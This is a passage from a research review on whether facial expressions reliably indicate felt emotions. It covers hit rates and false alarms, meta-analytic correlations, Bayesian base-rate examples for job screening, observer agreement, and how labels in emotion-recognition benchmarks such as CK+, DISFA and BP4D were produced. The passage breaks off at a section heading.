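Reliability here means that people who feel the emotion often make the expression. "Hit rate" is a clearer name, because "reliability" also refers to agreement between coders. If 35 of 100 angry people scowl, the hit rate is 35 per cent. A high hit rate proves little by itself, because someone who scowls all day will also scowl whenever they are angry.

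Specificity therefore matters too. An expression is specific to an emotion if people who do not feel the emotion rarely make it. If people also scowl when they are confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion, a scowl is a poor sign of anger. The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the emotion who make the expression.

Generalisability means that both rates hold across studies, situations and cultures. Validity requires independent evidence that the person was in the emotional state. Barrett and colleagues think researchers almost never provide such evidence, because every measure of emotion depends on somebody's judgement, so they assess the literature on the other three criteria.

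The review counts a rate of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. These bands come from research in which viewers name the emotion in a photograph, not from the accuracy a diagnosis would require. The review also applies them to correlations, so a hit rate of 30 per cent and a correlation of 0.30 both count as weak, although they measure different things.

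By these standards, the evidence on spontaneous expressions in adults from industrialised countries showed weak reliability, both in and outside the laboratory. Specificity was unknown, because most researchers had not reported how often the expression appeared without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events among people in small, remote societies, although claims that expressions are universal depend heavily on research with such people.

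### The meta-analysis

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They calculated three averages:

| What the studies measured | Average |
|---|---|
| How often the full predicted expression occurred, coded with FACS | 0.13 |
| How often a full or partial expression occurred, coded with FACS or another system | 0.23 |
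| Correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and of the predicted expression | 0.30 |

Across studies, the average hit rate, meaning the share of people experiencing an emotion who showed the predicted expression, was about 13% for the whole expression and about 23% for at least part of it. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples by more than chance would explain.

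Barrett and colleagues quoted slightly different figures, 0.22 and 0.31, from an earlier version of the same project that covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, and Le Mau and colleagues repeated them. The 0.22 appears to correspond to the published 0.23, because the earlier version also counted partial expressions. The 0.13 is new in the published version and is lower because it includes only complete combinations of action units. In the earlier version, the averages for single emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 for occurrence and from 0.06 to 0.45 for the correlation.

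A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in reported emotion account for about 9 per cent (0.30 squared) of the variation in how strongly people show the expression. If we pick two people at random and both measures follow a normal distribution, the one who reports the stronger emotion will also show the stronger expression about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if expression and reported emotion were unrelated. Correcting for measurement error, as in the earlier example of smiles and reports, would raise the 60 per cent only to about 65.

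### Is 0.30 a large correlation?

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) argued the opposite from the same numbers. They found that the effects were as large as 1.5 times the average in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

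Witkower and his co-authors also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded studies of amusement, and studies that followed the same person across several occasions, from their main analysis of happiness. They argued that including these studies would have made the effects larger still.

Including studies of amusement almost certainly raises the average, because amusement produces the closest match between faces and feelings in the literature, especially when measured within one person. Whether those studies belong in the average is less clear. Ekman's theory counts amusement as a form of happiness, which is a good reason to include them. But smiling goes with other pleasant feelings much less closely, so an average dominated by jokes and funny films would be a poor guide to whether a job applicant who is pleased with an answer will smile. Studies that follow one person show whether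 that person smiles more when more amused, but software analysing a stranger's face for the first time has no record of how much that person usually smiles.

The larger disagreement is over what to compare the numbers with. The link between an emotion and its predicted expression is real and, compared with other effects in social psychology, fairly strong. But few of those other effects are meant to identify the state of a single person. Durán and Fernández-Dols were testing whether an emotion produces its own facial signal, and a signal that is missing in 77 to 87 per cent of cases is a poor one. Both conclusions are consistent with the numbers in the meta-analysis.

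Later writers have mostly favored the weaker interpretation. Patterson and colleagues, who see facial expressions as tools of social influence, describe the agreement between expressions and reported emotions as modest to low. Dawel and colleagues cite both sides and conclude that some expressions accompany some emotions more often than chance, but the relationship is weak and variable.

### Amusement compared with the basic emotions

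Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed laboratory experiments one emotion at a time and found differences between emotions that an overall average would hide. The most useful experiments staged a single clear event and counted how many people reacted with the expected facial movements.

| Emotion | Event | People who showed the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | hearing a joke | 57 per cent smiled (AU 12); 23 per cent also raised their cheeks |
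| Amusement | an experimenter clowning | all smiled with raised cheeks |
| Disgust | a scene in a horror film | 36 per cent wrinkled the nose; none raised the upper lip |
| Surprise | leaving the laboratory and finding a strange new room outside | 21 to 33 per cent for any one part of the expression |
| Fear | a frightening film | none showed the full expression; 18 per cent showed at least one part |
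| Anger | another child cheating in a game | 4 per cent showed an angry expression |

Surprise had the weakest link to its predicted expression in spontaneous behaviour. The events were often very surprising, but the full expression of raised brows, wide eyes and open mouth appeared in at most 7.6 per cent of people. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which students from seven countries posed the face they thought they would make for each emotion. Their poses matched the predicted expressions moderately to strongly for surprise, anger and fear, but only weakly for disgust and sadness. Disgust was therefore posed less predictably than surprise, even though its link to the predicted expression was stronger in spontaneous behaviour. Posed faces are a poor guide to how often people make an expression spontaneously.

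The predicted expression accompanied amusement most often, but a joke still produced the full combination of action units 6 and 12 in fewer than a quarter of listeners. The link was weaker for other pleasant feelings. For example, when people looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the average within-person correlation between smiling-muscle activity and their ratings was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men.

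In the reviewed studies, researchers observed the brow lowerer (AU 4) more often than any other movement in each of sadness, anger and fear. In one set of experiments, it was also the most common reaction to disgusting objects. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that it reflects something these states share, such as unpleasantness, frustration or mental effort. If so, a lowered brow may be good evidence that something is wrong or difficult, but not of which emotion the person feels.

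One standard explanation from defenders of basic emotion theory for the weak match between reported emotions and predicted expressions is that laboratory emotions are too mild to show on the face. Reisenzein and colleagues doubt this because moderate amusement is enough to produce smiles, and because the match is no closer when electrodes are used to detect muscle activity too faint to see. Direct tests also found no closer match when surprise was stronger. However, Rosenberg and Ekman found a closer match at more intense moments, as did a study of amusement.

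The other explanation is that people hide their feelings. This must sometimes be true, but participants sitting alone also showed weak links between emotion and expression for every emotion except amusement. People also smile more at something funny when a friend is present, which is the opposite of hiding. Reisenzein and colleagues argue that if neither explanation holds and the methods are sound, Ekman's theory must be modified or abandoned. The most conservative change would be to add a condition, which they call factor X, that must be present before an emotion shows on the face. For surprise, researchers have tested whether the event has to be complex, new, relevant to the person's goals or outside the field of view, and none of these was the missing condition. If no such change works, Reisenzein and colleagues think the theory must be abandoned, although they add that none of its rivals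 explains all the findings either.

Evidence from competitive tennis more strongly supports a close link. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* found that the intensity of players' feelings and expressions correlated within the same player at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. After won points, each one-unit increase in felt intensity roughly doubled the odds that two coders would both see a positive expression. These figures are for positive and negative expressions in general, which is a much less demanding test than looking for a particular combination of action units for a particular emotion.

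However, Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 judo winners smiled with raised cheeks. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the winner later reported being. This is what one would expect if expressions are social signals, as Fridlund argues.

### Viewers who did not know about the camera

People may adjust their faces when they know they are being filmed. Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, avoided this by recording people secretly with a computer's built-in camera. Alone at the computer, Japanese students watched four films chosen to cause surprise, amusement, disgust and sadness, and rated 16 emotions from 0 to 8 after each one. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the camera and deleted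 the recording of the one person who objected. Another recording failed, which left 29 people and 116 clips.

Two people who did not know the hypotheses chose the frame in each clip where the reaction looked strongest, and a certified FACS coder scored that frame. The researchers then looked for links between single action units and ratings, without requiring the whole predicted expression to appear.

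Several results were consistent with basic emotion theory. Each extra point of reported surprise multiplied the odds of a raised inner brow (AU 1) by 3.4, and each extra point of disgust multiplied the odds of a raised upper lip (AU 10) by 2.65. Viewers whose lip corners rose (AU 12) reported about two points more amusement than the others, and viewers who raised their upper eyelids (AU 5) reported more fear.

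However, the links involved only parts of the predicted expressions. Surprise did not predict the outer brow raiser or the upper lid raiser, both part of the predicted expression. The cheek raiser (AU 6), which many researchers treat as the mark of real enjoyment, did not predict happiness, while the lid tightener (AU 7) was associated with both happiness and contempt. The lip tightener (AU 23), part of the predicted expression for anger, was associated with sadness.

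The study is too small to establish which fragments matter. AU 1 appeared in only 12 of the 116 clips, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its link to surprise runs from 1.75 to 8.08. The researchers also used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors from 16 ratings, which tends to pick up some links that exist only in that sample, and they did not check the results on new viewers.

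A far larger study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, found similar links in 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, largely from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 of the 21 dimensions that the researchers found in people's reported feelings. The same movements tended to go with similar feelings in each region, though often at a different intensity in Japan. This is the best evidence that the average link is real and extends across industrialised countries. The researchers also report very large individual differences in what people felt.

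### Actors given the same emotion in different situations

Most studies use only one or two situations per emotion, so they cannot show how much an expression varies from one kind of anger to another. To address this, Le Mau and colleagues used photographs of professional actors portraying detailed, varied written scenarios. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The researchers had 839 people rate the scenarios for 13 emotions and assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. They then compared the action units in each photograph with the predicted expression.

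The match score uses the same formula as the Ekman-Friesen index, so 1 means the pose and the prediction contain exactly the same action units. The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. It reached 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe, although only two scenarios involved awe. Scenarios that people rated as more intense did not produce better matches.

The score is strict because it also falls when an actor adds movements. An actor who smiles with raised cheeks (6+12) and moves four other parts of the face scores only 0.50 for happiness, although the whole predicted expression is there. The modest agreement between the coders will have lowered the scores a little more. But actors probably match the predicted expressions more closely than people do in real life, since they are paid to make emotions visible and know the conventional faces. Even so, they portray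 anger without a scowl about 70 per cent of the time, so it is hard to attribute the weak results of other studies to mild emotions or shy participants.

### How likely a scowling person is to be angry

The studies so far mostly estimate the hit rate, p(scowl | anger). A recruiter or a piece of software that sees a scowl needs p(anger | scowl). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

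Suppose that 2,000 job applicants are answering questions on webcam, that 5 per cent of them are angry at a given moment, and that 35 per cent of angry people scowl. The last figure is generous, since Barrett puts it at about 25 per cent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the others scowl, because they are concentrating or the screen is too bright. Then 35 of the 100 angry applicants scowl, and so do 190 of the 1,900 who are not angry. Only about 16 per cent of the 225 scowling applicants are angry, so a program that labelled every scowl as anger would be wrong about five times out of six. It would also miss the 65 angry applicants who did not scowl.

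Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | People who are angry | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| 70% | 10% | 5% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 35% | 5% | 5% | 27% |
| 35% | 1% | 5% | 65% |
| 35% | 10% | 20% | 47% |
| 35% | 10% | 50% | 78% |

Doubling the hit rate helps as much as halving the false-alarm rate. But the hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, and even if every angry person scowled, only about a third of the scowling applicants would be angry. The false-alarm rate can fall much further, and the base rate varies widely between settings, so both matter more than the hit rate, which researchers have studied for decades. Under the cut-offs in the 2019 review, an expression with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would count as strongly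 supported, yet at a base rate of 5 per cent only about a third of the people showing it would feel the emotion.

The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption, but the photographs of actors suggest that it is not far off. Actors scowled for about 30 per cent of the anger scenarios, and half of their scowls came from scenarios about other emotions. Since 128 of the 604 scenarios involved anger, there were about 38 scowls for anger and 38 for other emotions, so the actors scowled in about 8 per cent of the other scenarios. Le Mau and colleagues describe the 50 per cent as specificity, but it is the probability of anger given a scowl, which depends on how many of the scenarios involved anger. If only 5 per cent of the scenarios had involved anger, about one scowl in six would have meant anger, much as in the interview example.

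False alarms can also come from people who feel the opposite emotion. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls spoke under conditions meant to make them angry, joyful or sad, and their own reports confirmed that the conditions worked. Their facial expressions of anger and sadness did not differ significantly across conditions. Facial expressions of joy were lowest in the sadness condition but did not differ significantly between joyful and angry speakers, so treating a joyful face as a sign of joy would have included many angry people.

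### A real link on average and a poor guide to individuals

The same assumed rates would produce a successful experiment. Suppose a researcher makes 100 people angry, keeps another 100 calm, and finds that 35 of the angry people and 10 of the calm ones scowl. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between being angry and scowling is 0.30, the same as the average in the meta-analysis, although that average is a correlation between intensities. Within the experiment, 78 per cent of the people who scowl are angry, partly because half the participants are. An article could accurately report that scowls go with anger, but a firm that relied on that finding to screen applicants would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

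Such a link can be useful for comparing groups. Suppose that 1,000 people watch an advertisement and the share who are angry rises from 5 to 20 per cent after an edit. The number scowling would rise from about 112 to 150, which is more than random variation would usually produce. The advertiser could suspect that the new version annoys people, but would not know which viewers it annoyed. The comparison works only if the other causes of scowling stay the same. If the edit also made the text harder to read, concentration could account for the whole increase.

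Knowing the situation can help in judging an individual's emotion, because it changes the base rate. If an interviewer has just insulted an applicant, and half of all applicants would be angry in that situation, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 50 to 78 per cent. Basic emotion theorists such as Keltner and Cordaro, who expect probabilistic links and look at voice, posture and gaze as well as the face, could reasonably claim this as a success for their approach. But most of that 78 per cent comes from knowing about the insult, because without that knowledge the same scowl gives a probability of 16 per cent.

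## What agreement among observers and experts can and cannot validate

Researchers who have no report from the person filmed usually show the clip to several viewers, collect a label or rating from each, and use the majority choice or the average rating as the observer consensus. If seven of ten viewers call a job applicant's smile happy, two call it polite and one calls it nervous, the clip enters the database as "happy" under the majority rule.

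If seven of ten viewers label a clip "happy", that label is good evidence of what the clip conveys to people like them, which is what a studio needs to know if it wants an animated character to look happy. But seven votes out of ten are compatible with anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent of similar viewers choosing "happy", and viewers from other cultures may not read the face as showing a feeling at all. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes studies with Himba people in Namibia and Hadza people in Tanzania, who had little exposure to Western culture. When researchers gave them no emotion words, they tended to describe what a face was doing, such as looking or smelling, without naming a feeling behind it. Agreement among American students about the same faces would therefore only show how American students read them.

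### From agreement to feeling

Many people also treat agreement among observers as evidence of what the person felt. They assume that each emotion produces its own facial pattern, which other people have evolved or learned to recognise. They infer that observers who agree on a label are responding to the same pattern, and that the emotion caused it. Tcherkassof and Dupré trace a formal version of this view to the psychologist Ross Buck, whose 1985 "readout hypothesis" holds that expressions evolved to make emotional states directly accessible to others.

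Ten viewers are unlikely to all write "happy" by coincidence, so their agreement needs a common cause. That cause could be the person's emotion, but it could also be the language, culture and beliefs about faces that the viewers share.

Agreement among observers does not show that anyone felt the emotion, and this is clearest for faces with no emotion behind them. Tcherkassof and Dupré mention the Laocoön, an ancient marble sculpture whose face anyone can recognise as suffering. The nineteenth-century neurologist Duchenne concluded that no muscle could produce its expression. According to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, people agree about the emotion in neutral faces, and even in written letters of the alphabet, about as much as they do about expressions. In *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) had psychology graduates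 rate AI-generated portraits for 40 emotions. The raters agreed most on elation, although the portraits did not show real people who could have felt it.

*A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling* suggests that participants may be answering a different question from the one researchers intend. Instructions seldom define emotion, so participants may be reporting how people would normally label a face like the one shown. Their agreement would then resemble English speakers' agreement that the word "sorry" expresses regret, which does not show that a person who says it feels regret.

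Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. One such assumption may be that happiness makes people smile and anger makes them frown, which Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* calls folk wisdom. Viewers who share this belief will agree that a smiling person is happy, whether or not the belief is true. To infer the applicant's feelings from their agreement, a researcher needs evidence from outside the panel that people whom viewers call happy in such clips usually are happy.

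### Choosing from a list

Most studies of emotion perception use forced choice, in which a viewer picks an answer from a short list. Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019) argue that the emotion words on the list act as context and raise agreement, which researchers then report as accuracy.

*Recognition of Emotions From Facial Point-Light Displays* gives an idea of how much a list can add. Its 37 participants watched moving points of light that traced a face's movements and named the emotion both in their own words and from a list.

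| Emotion | Correct in own words | Correct from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 93.2% | 100% |
| Happiness | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Anger | 56.8% | 75.7% |
| Disgust | 37.8% | 81% |

The list made little difference for surprise and happiness, which people recognised anyway, but it more than doubled the score for disgust. Some of the gain is guessing, which researchers can estimate. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* uses a standard correction, where *n* is the number of options:

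corrected score = (share correct − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

If the list had four words, correcting for guessing would lower the 81 per cent for disgust to 75 per cent, still twice the score without a list. The Hadza participants also agreed less when they labelled faces freely than when they chose a face from an array, even after this correction.

The formula assumes that people guess blindly, but they can also rule options out. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* gives the example of a cackling face offered with "amusement", "anger", "sadness" and "boredom". A viewer who would not have thought of "amusement" can still choose it by eliminating the others, so the MET offers several plausible answers instead. Tcherkassof and Dupré also cite seven experiments by DiGirolamo and Russell, who found that high agreement can be an artefact of the standard method. Other research they cite found that viewers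 may sort the same face as sad or fearful depending on the words available, and that recently seen faces can change their answer.

When observers answer in their own words, someone has to decide whether "annoyed" or "grossed out" counts as disgust. A strict scorer will find less agreement than a lenient one, so part of the gap in the table may come from the scoring.

### Faces chosen because people agreed on them

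Researchers also raise agreement by discarding faces that viewers disagree about. *Revealing Variations in Perception of Mental States from Dynamic Facial Expressions* describes a study in which one author proposed a word for each expression and the team kept it if three other authors agreed. Another set required all four judges to agree, and a third required eight of ten.

Such small panels accept many faces with doubtful labels. If 60 per cent of all viewers would choose a given word for a face, four randomly chosen judges will all choose it about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Out of 200 such faces, about 26 would enter the collection with unanimous agreement, although 40 per cent of viewers would disagree with each label. The rule requiring eight of ten judges to agree would admit about 33.

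Schuhmann and colleagues used a similar filter for one of their training sets. One annotator checked each of 19,999 generated images for a target emotion, a second checked the images that passed, and a third checked those that passed again. About 9,100 images (45 per cent) passed all three checks. These images all have unanimous labels, so someone who sees only them would not learn how often annotators rejected the intended emotion.

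### Context and the eight-second clip

The context around a face can change which emotion most viewers see in it. In an experiment, Aviezer and colleagues presented the same standard expression of disgust in two contexts, and most participants called it anger in one and disgust in the other. The face was identical, so the context must have produced the difference.

In *When human coders and machines disagree on the meaning of facial affect*, Hoque, el Kaliouby and Picard (2009) studied how agreement changes when coders lose the context. Their videos showed students working with AutoTutor, a program that teaches computer literacy through conversation. Two trained judges watched whole sessions and labelled the student's state at various moments. The researchers kept the moments on which both judges agreed, cut an eight-second clip around each, shuffled the clips, and gave them to three new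 coders. As noted earlier, agreement was high on the full videos and below chance on the clips.

The high kappa of 0.71 is for the two trained judges only. *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues, 2006) reports the original ratings of all 28 students. The judges had to label the student's state every 20 seconds and could also stop the video at any other moment. Their kappa was 0.71 at these extra moments but 0.31 at the regular stops.

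The new coders agreed poorly but clearly better than chance. The phrase "below chance" compares their raw agreement with the researchers' chance estimate of 51 per cent, which was based on how common each label was in their data. The coders matched the judges' labels on 38 to 50 per cent of clips and each other's on 41 to 54 per cent. But their kappas, which already allow for chance, were between 0.25 and 0.46, which implies a chance level of only 15 to 19 per cent.

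The coders agreed with one another (kappa 0.31 to 0.46) about as well as the judges had at the regular stops with the whole session in view. The coders' clips were probably easier than average, though, because both judges had agreed on every one. The comparison therefore suggests that context helps, but it doesn't show how much, because the coders and judges also differed in training.

Agreement was above 80 per cent for delight and lowest for frustration and confusion. The action units suggest one reason the clips were hard to label. When judges coded a fifth of the recordings for facial movement, the lip corner puller (AU 12) was a sign of both delight and frustration. A coder who can see that the tutor has just rejected the student's answer has good reason to read a smile as frustration, though the same smile looks like delight in a shuffled clip of the face.

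### Forty emotions and thirty viewers

EmoNet-Face-HQ, Schuhmann and colleagues' test set, contains 2,500 generated portraits. The team hired 13 people with verified psychology degrees through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked them to follow detailed guidelines instead of intuition. Each portrait received four ratings on each of 40 emotions, from 0 for absent to 7 for most intense. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so 0 against 7 counts 49 times as much as 0 against 1.

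Average agreement between two raters was 0.20. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, but it is far below the 0.60 that psychologists conventionally call good, even though the team had already removed portraits with ambiguous expressions. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.58 for elation to −0.08 for interest, where raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, reanalysed these ratings before using them to score software. They found a kappa of 0.468 for the five emotions on which raters agreed most and 0.163 for the other 35. One portrait received ratings of 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief. Many of the 40 emotions are close in meaning or hard to read from a still face. Most are also absent from most portraits, which lowers kappa as it does for rare action units.

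The short videos in *Chehre* had many more viewers per face. To make them, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked 203 students to act out 40 emojis and transferred their movements to synthetic faces to protect their privacy. Another 1,242 students, about 30 per video, then chose the best and second-best label from up to six words, or "None". The words came from the performers' own descriptions of each emoji. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.305 for the first choice and 0.235 for the second.

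The wording of the labels probably accounts for some of this disagreement. The options for a single video could include "amazed", "excited" and "surprised", and an alpha for unordered categories counts a split between "amazed" and "excited" as heavily as one between "amazed" and "annoyed". The viewers came from one university, averaged 20 years of age and were about 70 per cent women, so large cultural or age differences are unlikely to explain the disagreement. A more varied panel might agree even less.

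### What averaging can repair

The average of many raters can be reliable even when kappa between two raters is low. The Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for totals over several clips, also applies to raters if *r* is the agreement between two raters and *k* is the number of raters averaged. At a pairwise reliability of 0.20, the mean of four raters has a reliability of 4 × 0.20 / (1 + 3 × 0.20), or 0.50, and the mean of ten has 10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20), or 0.71. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 raters. The benefit of averaging also differs by emotion. With an alpha of 0.58, four ratings of elation have a combined reliability of about 0.85, but averaging won't help with ratings of interest if raters agree on them no better than chance.

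Hallmen and colleagues report real ratings that can be used to check the theory behind the formula. For the five best emotions, agreement was 0.468 between two raters and 0.563 between the mean of three raters and the fourth. The theory predicts about 0.58 for the second figure.

Averaging still leaves the errors that viewers share, such as taking a polite smile for a happy one, and test theory can put a number on the limit this sets. If one viewer's ratings correlate with the felt emotion at *v*, the mean of *k* viewers correlates with it at *v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)). Assume that *v* is 0.15 and that viewers agree with one another at 0.20:

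| Number of viewers | Reliability of the mean | Correlation with felt emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.34 |

A larger panel predicts the felt emotion better, and going from one viewer to ten is worth the cost. Beyond ten, reliability keeps rising towards 1 while the correlation with the felt emotion barely changes, so reporting only reliability makes the labels look like a much better record of feeling than they are.

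### Observers compared with the person's own report

Tcherkassof and Dupré compared the labels of observers and of software with what people said they felt. A company recruited 358 people for what it called a study of an ergonomic visual task. Each sat alone and either watched videos or used a computer, for example to test faulty software, while a hidden camera filmed them. Afterwards they rated how much they had felt each of 12 emotions, from 0 to 5. Students then watched 232 of the recordings, with about 29 students per recording, and labelled the stretches that seemed emotional. The researchers labelled each recording with the basic emotion that had the highest overall score and compared it with the basic emotion the person had rated highest.

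Observers' labels matched the main emotion people reported in 62 of the 144 recordings that could be compared, or 43 per cent, with a kappa of 0.19. Observers recognised all four people who reported mainly disgust, but none of the six who reported mainly fear, three of whom they labelled happy. Half of the 144 people reported mainly happiness, so labelling every recording "happiness" would have scored 50 per cent. That would have given a kappa of 0, however, so the observers did detect some differences between people. Tcherkassof and Dupré contrast the 43 per cent with an average of 65 per cent in earlier research, most of which used posed expressions and forced choice.

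Affdex, a commercial program that classifies facial expressions, matched the self-reports of the people filmed 30 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.07. Its kappa with the observers was 0.18, about the same as the observers' kappa with the self-reports.

The study probably understates what observers can do. Some recordings lasted nearly 25 minutes, and a single rating had to cover the whole task. People who mainly felt curious or bored were classified by whichever of the six basic emotions they had rated highest, and more than a third of the self-reports had no single highest emotion. Scatter among observers probably does not explain the poor match, because averages across 29 observers should be fairly stable. Tcherkassof and Dupré consider the results more favourable to the constructivist view of emotion than to basic emotion theory, but a poor match would also follow from Fridlund's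 account of expressions as social signals.

The AutoTutor ratings can be used to measure both agreement between judges and accuracy against students' own labels. At the moments they chose to mark, the two judges agreed with each other at 0.71 but with the students at only 0.31 and 0.24. Over all moments, the figures were 0.36 between the judges and 0.14 and 0.16 with the students. The students labelled themselves while watching a recording of their face and screen, the same material the judges saw, so the difference is not due to one side having a better view.

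Meeting the person face to face may not help much either. In a study by Scherer and Ceschi that Tcherkassof and Dupré describe, airport staff who handled lost-luggage claims judged what passengers were feeling. The staff knew exactly what had gone wrong, yet their judgements had very little relation to the passengers' own ratings.

### What expertise adds

Database descriptions often say that experts supplied the labels, which can mean experts in FACS or experts in emotion. FACS certification tests whether a coder can see that the lip corners rose, not whether the coder knows why. Two coders who learned the same table of predicted expressions may both read 6+12 as happiness in an anxious applicant. Their training would increase their agreement without making them more accurate about the applicant's feelings.

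People can earn a psychology degree without being tested on whether they can tell what strangers feel. Schuhmann and colleagues compared their raters with one another and with software, but not with untrained people, so we cannot tell from the 0.20 what the degrees contributed. Training for a specific rating task does seem to improve consistency. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), trained annotators rated engagement in gameplay videos more reliably than the best untrained crowdworkers. That result is evidence about reliability, and the task did not involve reading faces.

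Graesser and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of training on accuracy. Their two judges, trained in FACS and in the characteristics of tutoring conversations, matched the students' own labels better than untrained fellow students did (0.14 and 0.16 against 0.08). The researchers could not say whether knowledge of faces or of tutoring made the difference. Practice may also have helped, because the judges labelled all 28 sessions while each fellow student labelled one. The trained judges still agreed with each other much more than with the students they were judging.

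### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers who keep only the majority label treat minority answers as noise. Schuhmann and colleagues instead attribute most disagreement to ambiguous faces, partly because agreement varied so much between emotions. Azari and colleagues think software should reproduce the spread of answers, and some developers train models on it.

Ambiguity could explain why agreement varies between emotions, but so could overlapping categories, such as interest, concentration and contemplation, or emotions too rare for a high kappa. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They argue that these can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. For example, a clearer definition of "interest" may help if the term is vague, but it will not help if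 a still picture of a face lacks the evidence that viewers need.

Asking the same viewers to label the video again would separate some of these causes of disagreement. If a viewer calls the applicant's smile nervous today and happy next week, much of the disagreement is noise. If the viewer keeps saying "nervous" while others keep saying "happy", the difference is stable and may be worth recording. The kappa of 0.20 and the alpha of 0.305 each measure agreement between different people, so we cannot tell from them whether the raters' disagreement was noise or stable.

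Recording the spread of opinion also takes many viewers. If exactly half of all viewers see relief in a face, four raters will split two against two only 37.5 per cent of the time and will be unanimous 12.5 per cent of the time. Among thirty viewers, the share who see relief would usually fall between 32 and 68 per cent, which is rough but usable. EmoNet-Face-HQ therefore has too few ratings per portrait to show how opinion divides on a single face, whereas Chehre has enough for an estimate.

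How to interpret disagreement among viewers depends on what the label is for. If it records whether a job applicant's lip corners moved, or what the applicant felt, viewers who disagree cannot all be right. If it records how the applicant comes across, "60 per cent happy, 40 per cent nervous" is a better label than "happy", and a recruiter might want to know about the 40 per cent. The 60 per cent is a share of viewers, not the probability that the applicant was happy. To estimate that probability, a researcher would have to collect many clips that divided viewers 60 to 40 and find out what share of the people in them reported being happy.

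## How the labels in emotion recognition benchmarks were made

Benchmarks are shared collections of images or video with fixed reference labels, which researchers use to train and compare systems. Most of the well-known ones date from 2010 to 2020 and are still in use. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, count AffectNet (photographs from the web), Aff-Wild2 (online video) and DISFA (laboratory video) among the major ones. *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) tests on two sets of film clips, DFEW and FERV39k, which it describes as widely used. *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) names IEMOCAP and MELD as the two most common choices for emotion in conversation. *Event-Level Emotion Recognition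 in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis* (2026) cites FER2013, which is more than ten years old, among other datasets.

### Action units in the laboratory

The Extended Cohn-Kanade database (CK+) contains 593 videos of 123 people, all making expressions on instruction. According to *Unique Class Group Based Multi-Label Balancing Optimizer for Action Unit Detection* (2020), coders marked action units only in the peak frame, where the expression is strongest. The mean kappa for these labels is therefore the apex figure given earlier, 0.82, which is good agreement on an easy task. The labels don't cover how a movement begins or fades, and a detector trained only on peak frames sees few of the half-formed movements common in ordinary recordings. CK+ also has seven emotion categories, but these don't show what people felt, because they were following instructions.

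DISFA is closer to ordinary behaviour because its expressions are spontaneous. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) lists it as video of 27 people watching a four-minute film, with labels for 12 action units. The labels include the intensity of each unit. But the sample is small, and everyone in it reacted to the same film.

BP4D is unusual in covering two of the three targets, movement and felt emotion. Because its coders scored only the most active 20 seconds or so of each task, movements are more frequent in the coded frames than in the task as a whole. If a student lowers their brow for 10 of those 20 seconds and at no other time in a two-minute task, AU 4 is present in half of the coded frames but in only about 8 per cent of the task. Developers who train on BP4D can expect much lower base rates in a webcam interview.

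### Photographs from the web

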